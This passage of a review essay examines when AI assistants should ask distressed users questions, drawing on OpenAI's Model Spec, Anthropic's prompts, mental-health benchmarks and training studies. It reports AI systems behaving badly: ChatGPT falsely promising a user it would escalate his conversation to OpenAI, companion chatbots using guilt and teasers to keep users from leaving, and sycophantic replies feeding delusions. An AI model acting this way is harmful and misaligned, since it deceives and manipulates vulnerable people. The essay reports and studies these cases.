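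Making people contribute before they get a result can also have benefits. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six ways to slow down or restrict a writing assistant, some of which required users to supply their own material. Each made the task longer and more work for the 24 participants, but also increased their sense that the text was theirs. If the bereaved user writes to their brother, a few questions about what they want to say might be worth the effort, because the brother may well notice if the letter isn't in the user's own voice. Participants reacted differently to the same restriction depending on their goals and how they worked, so a fixed number of questions is unlikely to suit everyone.

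These studies suggest that the burden of a question in an emotional conversation grows with the number of questions and falls when the answer visibly improves the reply. They don't give a figure for this burden, which was c in the invented example. A researcher could measure it more directly by asking distressed users one question, a series or none, and recording how many stop replying.

### Private disclosures

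A question can lead people to reveal things they hadn't planned to share. If the assistant asks what happened at the hospital, the user may describe their mother's illness, their brother's drinking and a dispute over money. The mother and brother aren't in the conversation and never agreed to have this information shared. Asking what kind of help the user wants is much less intrusive, since an answer like "I'd just like to talk" reveals very little. The privacy concerns therefore come mainly from follow-up questions and risk questions, and answers to risk questions can be extremely sensitive.

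People can also open up to a kind assistant without being asked a question. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who had lost his father said that ChatGPT responded like a human who genuinely cared, and that he opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden. He credited the caring tone and didn't mention being asked anything.

Disclosure may also become a habit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time, and 439 of them completed a second survey. Those who had disclosed more about themselves at the start also tended to disclose more later. The link was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship. Using a chatbot for companionship was much more persistent, at 0.49. The link in disclosure may exist because some people are more open than others, and the survey didn't examine what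 the chatbots asked.

Disclosing more can benefit the user. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who used a chatbot for support had told nobody else about it. For them, a question from the chatbot might prompt the only conversation they have about the problem. Privacy makes that conversation easier, but it also means that nobody else can warn them about what they are disclosing.

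Some users do see a risk in confiding in a chatbot. A participant in the test of chatbot interviewers said that a human might eventually forget what they had said, "but a chatbot will never forget". Users can't rely on the assistant to explain what happens to their words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had led Brooks to believe that he was saving the world, and when he wanted to report this, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A grieving user who asks who will read their answers could also get a confident but false reply.

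None of this research compared how much distressed people reveal to an assistant that asks questions with how much they reveal to one that doesn't. Questions almost certainly draw out private facts, since most of them are meant to. Whether people later regret those disclosures or are harmed by them has been argued about but not measured.

### Questions at the end of every reply

An assistant that ends every reply with a question gives the user no easy point at which to end the conversation. In the Croatian news article *Mračna strana chatbotova* (tportal), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association argues that design choices such as follow-up questions and first-person pronouns help people feel close to chatbots and increase engagement. The article gives no measurement of how much the questions contribute.

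The nearest experiment, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), tested more aggressive messages, which a companion chatbot sends when the user tries to leave. Some hinted that the user was about to miss something, and others made the chatbot sound hurt or neglected. All the manipulative messages increased engagement after the goodbye on all three measures. After the hints, all participants expressed curiosity, often with a reply such as "Sure what is it?", and only 4.1% reacted negatively.

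Ordinary closing questions, such as "Have you managed to eat today?", are much milder. They aren't meant to keep the user from leaving, and they usually come before the user has shown any wish to leave. In the experiment, the researchers needed a separate category for polite replies from people who were leaving, and they suggest that some replied because it would have been rude not to. A user might still answer an ordinary closing question for the same reason, and then be asked another.

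The messages that sounded hurt may also have made some people leave sooner because the chatbot seemed needy, a drawback for a company that wants longer conversations. An assistant that keeps asking questions after the user has started to end the conversation could put people off in a similar way, so closing questions may not prolong every conversation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience, or told users that their ideas had grand significance. This doesn't prove that the messages prolonged the conversations, because such messages may be more likely in conversations that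 are already long and intense. The participants were also an unusual group, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. The behaviours most strongly linked to longer conversations were very different from asking a clarifying question, such as how someone slept.

A long conversation isn't necessarily a sign of dependence, and researchers disagree about how common dependence is. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* cites an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 36% of whom said that patients had become dependent on a chatbot. The survey figure doesn't show what share of patients were dependent. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) covers an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted or feared that they might be. The researchers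 point to loneliness, instant feedback, agreeable replies and a Character.AI message that warned departing users they would lose "the love we shared". Such posts can show what dependence feels like, but not how often it occurs or which feature caused it.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some people talk to a companion chatbot every day and others play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group reported having used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had gone back to the games. The chatbot group had been assigned a chatbot rather than seeking one out, so the result may not hold for someone lonely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with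 robots and chatbots but no convincing evidence of true attachment or a distinct addiction.

None of these studies isolated the effect of closing questions, but an experiment similar to the one in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) could. That study compared text and voice chatbots, and personal and non-personal topics, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use at the start and end. A new experiment could give half its participants an assistant that ends every reply with a question, and the other half the same assistant without the closing questions.

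Asking once what kind of help a person wants is a different practice, and it could shorten a conversation. If the bereaved user says they only need the number of a local bereavement group, the assistant can give it and stop there.

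## What developers and professional bodies tell assistants to do

An assistant that gives advice without first asking a clarifying question may be doing what its developer wants. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and the system prompts for its own apps. These texts are evidence of what the companies intend, but they don't show whether the intended behavior helps users.

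### OpenAI's rules on distress and on asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) says that in mental health discussions, the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid judging or diagnosing, and gently encourage further support where appropriate. The assistant should help the user feel heard and explore what they are experiencing, rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. It should also point to resources that could lead to more help.

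Under a different rule, the assistant should be practical and suggest specific things to do when a user asks for advice. The assistant therefore has to judge whether a message concerns mental health and whether the user is asking for advice. The bereaved user hasn't asked for advice, but it is less clear whether three weeks of grief and a silent brother count as a mental health matter.

Users and companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override some of these defaults. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and the mental health section is at "user" level. A user can override it by writing "skip the sympathy, I need a plan", and a company can override it to make a coaching app more directive, for example. The rule on clarifying questions is a "guideline", the weakest level, which context alone can override.

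Under that rule, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The invented example used the same comparison, and asking was worthwhile only if its burden, c, was small enough. OpenAI also tells the assistant to attempt an answer by default and mention what information would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

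OpenAI's examples for this rule are about tasks. If a user asks for a Valentine's card for their husband, the assistant should first find out what tone they want, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean the city in New York and invite a correction. The mistakes OpenAI lists include a mistaken payment and a text sent to an ex instead of a spouse. OpenAI doesn't list giving advice to someone who wanted to be heard, so the assistant has to judge for itself how harmful that would be.

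OpenAI also suggests replacing a trivial question with an assumption that the user can correct. The assistant could tell the bereaved user, "I'm happy to just listen, and I can offer ideas about your brother whenever you'd like them." The user learns that both kinds of help are available and doesn't have to choose. But someone who wants advice still has to ask for it, which may be hard for a person who already feels like a burden.

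### What the approved replies do

The Spec pairs many rules with sample messages and replies that OpenAI marks as compliant or violations. The table shows eight of the compliant replies to people with personal troubles.

| The user | What the approved reply offers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Still grieves for a father who died last year and thinks friends are tired of hearing about it | Sympathy, several suggestions, an offer to listen | Nothing |
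| Feels lonely tonight | Talk about what is on the user's mind, or about something else | "What would help you most right now?" |
| Feels a bit sad | Sympathy, a chance to talk, a distraction | Whether the user wants to talk about it |
| Cheated on a girlfriend and wonders whether she will forgive it | Sympathy, general insights, ideas for next steps, listening | Whether the user wants to talk more about feelings or hopes |
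| Isn't sure about a partner and asks whether to break up | A suggestion to think back to when the feelings changed | What felt different or was happening then |
| Feels like giving up on all their friends | Sympathy, a warning about feeling more alone | Whether they have thought of telling their friends or someone else they trust |
| Wants to starve without others noticing | Sympathy, a warning | Permission to suggest alternatives |
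| Says they might kill themselves | Sympathy, encouragement to reach out, crisis contacts | Nothing |

The reply to the lonely user comes closest to asking what kind of help the user wants. Its question leaves room for the user to ask for solutions, though the assistant mentions only two kinds of conversation. In its note on this sample, OpenAI praises the reply for warmth that doesn't escalate closeness, so the question may not be what OpenAI meant the sample to teach. The reply about cheating describes a fuller range of help, including listening and ideas for next steps, but its final question offers only two topics to talk about. None of the eight replies directly asks whether the user wants solutions, listening or information.

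A clearer example is a sample in which a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The assistant offers to look up analysts' reports or to talk about what interested the user in the shares, then asks, "How would you like to proceed?"

In the grief sample, which is the most relevant to the bereaved user, the assistant takes a different approach. The user asks for nothing, but the assistant suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal and a project in the father's memory, with three examples of such a project. It offers to listen only after making these suggestions. In its note, OpenAI praises the reply for understanding the user's emotional state "while offering potential paths forward".

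The sample's suggestions are hard to reconcile with the instruction not to focus on fixing. They can be defended because this user has run out of friends to talk to, and a support group would meet that practical need. They are also about coping with grief rather than solving a quarrel. But a model that learned to imitate this sample would probably give the bereaved user sympathy, a list and an offer to listen in one reply. An AI judge tends to reward such replies for covering several possible needs, as Zhang and colleagues found with unclear requests.

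In the dieting reply, the assistant ends by asking, "Can I suggest some alternative ways to get to what you want?" The user can refuse, but the question offers help with getting what they want, which is to starve in secret. The assistant doesn't ask how much they have been eating or whether they have fainted, which a clinician would probably want to know first. In the sample about giving up on friends, the assistant phrases its advice as a question, as counsellors and mothers often do.

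OpenAI also says that a question at the end of a reply should be relevant and specific, and asked to help tailor the conversation to the user's goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". When a user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye too, and OpenAI labels "Is there anything else I can help you with?" a violation. When a user only says thank you, OpenAI labels almost the same question compliant, because the user may not have finished.

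Steven Adler analysed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, he recommends a higher threshold for asking follow-up questions as one way to reduce the harm from conversations that feed delusions. Assistants could follow this recommendation and still ask one early question about the kind of help a person wants.

### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

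In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that when a user faces a personal decision, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer. The company described its approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding" and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions was coming soon.

In the same statement, OpenAI says an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness instead of relying only on whether users liked an answer at the time. Measuring long-term usefulness would help with the problem of single-turn ratings.

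The Spec's sample from that October follows the same policy. The assistant tells the user that only they can decide, then asks about when their feelings began to change. In OpenAI's example of a violation, the assistant simply answers yes and says that merely asking the question means the relationship is over.

A user who asks a direct question and gets another question back may reasonably find this evasive. A friend with an opinion would usually give it. Withholding an opinion can also be paternalistic, because it assumes that an adult can't hear a view and reject it. If the user has described a partner who hits them, a balanced list of pros and cons would be a poor response.

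OpenAI considers deciding for people the greater threat to their autonomy. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions and doesn't steer them. Restraint also makes practical sense because the assistant has only one side of the story, possibly told on the worst day of the relationship. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 agreed more with the accounts of people who were venting. A verdict based on such an account could mostly repeat the user's own anger as if it were outside advice.

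This is a good argument against giving a confident verdict, but a weaker one against giving any view. An assistant could say that the relationship sounds unhappy from what the user has described, that it has heard only their side, and that a particular fact would change its view. The Spec has no example of such a reply. Its example of a violation is so crude that almost any other reply looks better, and it doesn't settle the difficult choice between giving a tentative view and giving none.

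Users may not be able to waive the rule against making decisions for people, because the break-up sample is in a section with "root" authority, which no user or app developer can override. Read literally, the rule would still apply to someone who wrote, "I've thought it through for months and I want your honest opinion." But the assistant could probably give that person a tentative opinion without breaking the rule, since an opinion needn't make the decision for them.

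OpenAI's promise to guide users rather than decide for them covers only high-stakes decisions. That distinction matters if the bereaved user asks whether to cut off their brother, but much less if they ask how to word a note. Answering a request for wording with questions about the relationship would be over-questioning.

### The Spec of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (Dicki, 2026) reports that a December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, developed with input from the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another version, from 18 August 2026, that clarifies what relationships between assistants and teenagers are suitable.

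The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI argues that how a model responds should depend on each user's preferences, which the model should learn from feedback and context. The 2025 grief sample belonged to the style guidance, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted then than of what it wants now.

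OpenAI now directly warns against paternalism, where a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. It also warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. The model can raise something the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

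When applied to the kind of help someone wants, this guidance favours checking over silently guessing. An assistant would be substituting its own judgement for the bereaved user's if it concluded that they "really" need to make peace with their brother and steered every reply that way. But the passage doesn't mention grief or listening, and its example is an email.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes other new examples about when to ask. In these, a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later request a chocolate cake, the model asks one question and orders the cake if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it doesn't ask, because the earlier instruction wasn't meant to cover that.

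The same reasoning could make it unnecessary to ask what kind of help the user wants. If the bereaved user wrote last month, "When I talk about my family, please just listen," the assistant can listen without asking. If the user now asks for a draft of a letter, that request shows they want more than listening this time. Infobae describes another example, in which the model compares job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, provided it states the assumption and makes it easy to correct. An old preference is weaker evidence when someone is grieving, because what they want can change within a day.

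*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The sweets and cupcakes fit that description. A message that asks for nothing and doesn't show what the sender wants would be a harder and more useful example.

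### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. In the January 2026 constitution, it explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways and leaves more to Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action.

Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice tailored to the person's situation, without defensive caution driven by worry about liability. That leaves Claude more room to give an opinion about a user's boyfriend than OpenAI's August 2025 statement left ChatGPT. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while helping them find other support in their life. Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there is no sign of risk.

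The system prompts are more specific about questions. In its published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. The first instruction is close to OpenAI's default of attempting an answer before asking. The second would also prevent a model from asking several questions at once, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found their counselling model had learned to do.

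"Answer before asking" works well for "What should I say to my brother?" but is harder to apply to the bereaved user's message, which contains no request. Claude would arguably comply either by treating sympathy as the answer and then asking what would help, or by treating the message as a request for advice and producing the list of steps.

In the same prompt, Anthropic warned Claude against reflective listening that reinforces or amplifies negative feelings. A model that repeatedly restates someone's despair in stronger words could make it worse. Anthropic revises its prompts with new models, so the current instructions may differ.

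### Why risk questions follow different rules

Asking users what kind of help they want serves their preferences, so they lose little by declining to answer. Clinicians, by contrast, ask about suicide because the answer can change what has to happen next. A person who thinks about death but has no plan needs a different response from one who has tablets ready to take. Most people may answer no, but the question is still worth asking if it identifies the few who are in danger.

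Clinicians often ask about suicide in a set order. Those using the Columbia protocol, a widely used screening tool, first ask whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If the person has had such thoughts, the clinician then asks about method, intent and plan. Clinicians also ask everyone about past suicidal behaviour. In 2014, Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, none of which involved chat assistants. No study had found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked such questions, though many people fear that asking plants the idea.

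Clinicians have applied similar expectations to AI. *K-Bench* (2026) tests models in simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence, using a rubric that clinicians developed. Its risk questions cover the type of risk, how immediate it is, the person's history, what makes things worse, what protects them, how they are coping and whether they have sought help. The ten-person panel that guided the work included clinicians and people who had received mental health support from therapists and from AI.

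OpenAI's 2025 sample reply to the user who might kill themselves is incomplete by that rubric. It gives a phone line and a text line to contact if the user is in immediate danger or thinking about harming themselves. The user has just said they are thinking about it, but the assistant doesn't ask whether they have a plan or whether anyone is with them. In another sample, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. In the approved reply, the assistant expresses concern and suggests a helpline but again doesn't ask what the rope is for.

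Another OpenAI rule may discourage that question. In its section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI says the assistant should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. The aim is to stop it from interrogating people with innocent requests, such as a student calculating the volume of a spherical bomb. A question about suicidal thoughts has a different purpose, which is to help the assistant decide how to support someone. But in the rope case, the answer would also determine whether the assistant should refuse to name a hardware shop.

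Anthropic was more explicit in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. If Claude suspected a mental health crisis, it was to state its concern directly, offer suitable resources and avoid safety assessment questions. There are reasonable arguments for this. An assistant can't visit the person, call a relative or stay with them until help arrives, and a "no" to a safety question could be falsely reassuring. Someone who answers honestly and gets only a phone number may also feel worse for having answered.

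Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, and to concentrate on the person's needs and safety. A chatbot that ran through a checklist and announced a risk level would go against this guidance. It could still ask a single direct question and pay attention to the answer, which could help at the intermediate levels of risk where models have departed from expert judgement.

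Professional guidance is clearer about what chatbots shouldn't replace than about what they should ask. In its November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association tells people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) derived a standard for AI therapists by reviewing the therapy guides that major medical institutions use. They found that models including GPT-4o expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes responded inappropriately. Such guides are written for a continuing relationship between therapist and client, so they are a demanding standard for an assistant that someone consults once, for example about a funeral.

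The bereaved user's message probably doesn't call for a direct question about suicide. The Spec applies its safety approach to unstated danger only when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, and a death and a quarrel alone don't. A follow-up question such as "How have you been coping these last three weeks?" might reveal more. If the user then writes that they don't see the point of carrying on, their earlier wish to be listened to wouldn't be a reason not to ask about suicide.

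### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day as the October 2025 Spec, describes changes to how ChatGPT handles distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the models' replies. It retrained the default model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care. It also expanded access to crisis lines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

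OpenAI then tested the model on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. An automated grader checked the replies against OpenAI's own descriptions of good behaviour, and clinicians separately compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5, replies that complied | Updated GPT-5, replies that complied | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
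|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, so a compliance score above 90% partly reflects how OpenAI chose to settle their disagreements.

The figures also don't measure whether the model asked good questions. Both sample replies in the announcement end with a question. In the first, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The assistant encourages them to connect with others, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question could reveal something useful, such as a fear of being judged, but it also invites the user to keep talking to the assistant. In the second, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The assistant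 gives five calming exercises and a list of people to contact before asking what feels most frightening.

OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If the policy accepts sympathy and a crisis line as a complete reply, as the 2025 sample did, a model could score this well without asking any questions.

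OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, from September 2026, tests more directly whether assistants ask questions. It contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% involve no acute problem, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries contributed. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and a third reviewed them. The criteria include seeking context, giving practical guidance, showing empathy, respecting autonomy and judging urgency.

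Models have improved on this benchmark but are still weak at asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. This is consistent with the gap in the rules, since OpenAI's samples contain little guidance on either. OpenAI designed the test, graded it with its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results, which makes an unflattering finding somewhat more credible than a flattering one.

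In outside tests, the company mpathic, which works with AI developers, ran six models through 300 role plays about suicide of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. These models also generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports. They did worse in conversations about eating disorders, where users may present warning signs as discipline or fitness. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest overall score on suicide risk and notes that GPT-5.2 was especially consistent in avoiding harmful replies.

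The mental health company Spring Health leads another framework, VERA-MH, which gives chatbots separate ratings for how they assess potential suicide risk and how supportively they respond. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) reports meaningful differences between major commercial models on both ratings. Separate ratings are useful because a chatbot can reply warmly but fail to find out how much danger someone is in.

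OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* provides test prompts and code that outsiders can use to measure how well a model follows the Spec as a whole. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

None of these tests reports a separate score for asking users what kind of help they want. MentalHealthBench could provide one fairly easily, since about 650 of its conversations involve no acute problem. Clinicians could mark the ones where it is unclear what the user wants, then check whether each model asked, stated an assumption the user could correct, or just started giving advice.

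## Attempts to make models ask at the right moment

A developer who wants an assistant to ask the bereaved user one useful question can write an instruction, change how training scores questions, or let users choose the assistant's manner in advance. Instructions easily make an assistant ask more questions, but getting it to ask at the right moment has proved harder. Much of the training research uses tasks that have little in common with conversations about grief.

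### Telling a model to ask

Shaikh and colleagues tried an instruction on GPT-3.5 in the same crowd-worker support chats in which it had seldom asked questions. They first read 160 turns in which a human supporter had asked a question or acknowledged something and the model had not. The most common omissions were empathetic acknowledgements (44%) and follow-up questions to get more information (27%). To correct these omissions, they instructed the model to clear up ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the person said, but to do so carefully, like a trained therapist. The instruction ended with "do not overuse them".

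| Support chats | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the instruction | Human supporters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turns with a follow-up question | 10.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% |
| Agreement with people on when to ask one | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Turns with a clarifying question | 0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Turns that only acknowledge | 1.1% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Despite the warning about overuse, the model went from asking too few follow-up questions to asking 50% more than people did. Its agreement with people on when to ask more than doubled but remained poor. Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement minimal, which seems harsh, since it closes over half the gap to the 0.36 that pairs of therapists and counsellors reached in a separate sample.

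Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28 of every 100 turns. The model asked in 11 without the instruction and 42 with it. Based on the rates and agreement scores, the human had also asked in about 5 of those 11 turns and about 18 of those 42. With the instruction, the model therefore asked in most of the turns where the human had, but it also asked in about 24 turns where the human had not, up from 6. The share of its questions that matched the human's stayed a little under half.

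The frequency and timing of questions are separate targets. One assistant might ask a bereaved user a question after the first message, then stay quiet while they describe the last days in hospital. Another might start with advice and interrupt the hospital story with a question. Each has asked once, so a developer who only counts questions can't tell them apart. An assistant that asks more questions will catch more of the right moments partly by luck.

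The crowd workers' timing isn't a perfect guide, since their replies did badly against newer ones in *HEART*. But another failure of the instruction doesn't depend on their skill. Even when told to acknowledge people, the model hardly ever replied with only "I see" or "I understand", as human supporters often did. Someone who wants to be listened to may need those short replies more than another question.

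Later tests of instructions also found that models asked too many questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask follow-up and clarifying questions while it helped people write. It often asked unnecessary ones, and one participant complained of getting the same questions "over and over". People took about 6% longer than with the same model without the instruction. The 2026 models that Baldo and colleagues tested with detailed clinical prompts also probed more than therapists did. Neither study repeated the comparison of timing with and without an instruction, so they don't show whether a current assistant would time its extra questions better than GPT-3.5 did.

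### Scoring a question by what follows it

Single-turn rating gives a question no credit for the better reply it makes possible. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried to fix this by rating two of the assistant's turns together. They used short factual questions that people can read in different ways, such as one about "football", which could mean soccer or the American game. Their procedure had five steps:

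1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays several users, each with a different answer in mind, and writes what each would reply to every clarifying question.
3. A model trained for this step reads each reply and gives that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer faces the same test, but every user gets the same one.
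5. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. These rankings become the preferences for training.

Suppose two users ask the same question about football, but one means soccer and the other means the American game. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while a good clarifying question can satisfy both. But if the model doesn't know the soccer answer, asking also satisfies only one, and the procedure favors a direct answer when the two options tie. It therefore discourages questions whose answers the model can't use. An assistant that would give the bereaved user the same list of steps whatever they said has no reason to ask what kind of help they want.

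The researchers measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's answers that are right and the share of expected answers that it finds. F1 is high only when both shares are high. If a question has four expected answers and the model gives two answers, one of them right, it scores 50% on the first share and 25% on the second, for an F1 of 33 out of 100.

| F1 on all test questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
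|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never asks | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, trained with single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained with two-turn scores | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained with two-turn scores | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The headline gain of 4 to 5 points is the difference between the two versions that always ask. It shows that two-turn scoring taught the models to ask better questions, but not that it taught them when to ask. The versions that could choose whether to ask did so about 60% of the time and scored only 3 to 4 points higher than those that never asked.

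F1 doesn't penalise asking, so it favours models that always ask. But the choices about when to ask were also weak. The Llama 2 version agreed with human judgements about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with the 52.1% it would have achieved by asking at random at the same rate. It was somewhat better at identifying when it could safely answer at once (61.9% against 55.4%).

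Another result suggests that the simulated users were too helpful. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.0 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should have been little to clarify. The model playing the user had been shown the answer that the user was meant to be looking for. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained that answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. A grieving person has no such answer in mind and may not know what would help until they have read it.

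The rule for ties also assumes that the burden of a question (c in the earlier invented example) is barely above zero, so a question that helps one more user in a hundred beats a direct answer even if it annoys the other 99. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out that a model free to choose how many questions to ask needs a penalty for each one. Otherwise it could keep asking forever, because every answer makes a correct result more likely.

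One suggestion is to multiply the final score by a number below 1 for every extra step. With a multiplier of 0.9, help worth 9 points would be worth 8.1 after one question and about 7.3 after two. The right multiplier for someone in distress is unknown, and it probably differs between questions like "Has your brother been in touch?" and "What do you need right now?"

A developer could still use two-turn rating for emotional support by asking the people who wrote the messages to judge. Each person would answer the assistant's clarifying question, read the next reply and say whether the exchange had helped. The developer would be wise to measure their distress as well as their approval.

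### Training on whole conversations

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer exchanges. Their training method, CollabLLM, simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply and scores the reply by how well those conversations turn out on average. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave much of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

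In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the CollabLLM model than with the same model without CollabLLM training, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Some praised its questions for raising things they hadn't thought of, though one person had to repeat information.

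This is good evidence for asking, because real people judged the assistant after seeing how its questions affected their work. But they all had a document to finish, and a question about tone or audience can visibly improve the next draft. The result may carry over quite well if the bereaved user wants to write to their brother, but less well if they want to talk about their mother, because then there is no draft to improve.

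The method also taught the model to ask when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on coding and gave it ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, and on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. If an unnecessary question is as bad as a missing one, the trained model makes better choices overall only when more than about a third of messages are ambiguous.

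The reward for interactivity may have contributed to this, although the researchers didn't test that on the passage questions. In emotional conversations, a model trained with such a reward could learn to end every reply with a question.

Simulated users are another weakness. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting models on writing tasks (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*). One simulator was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

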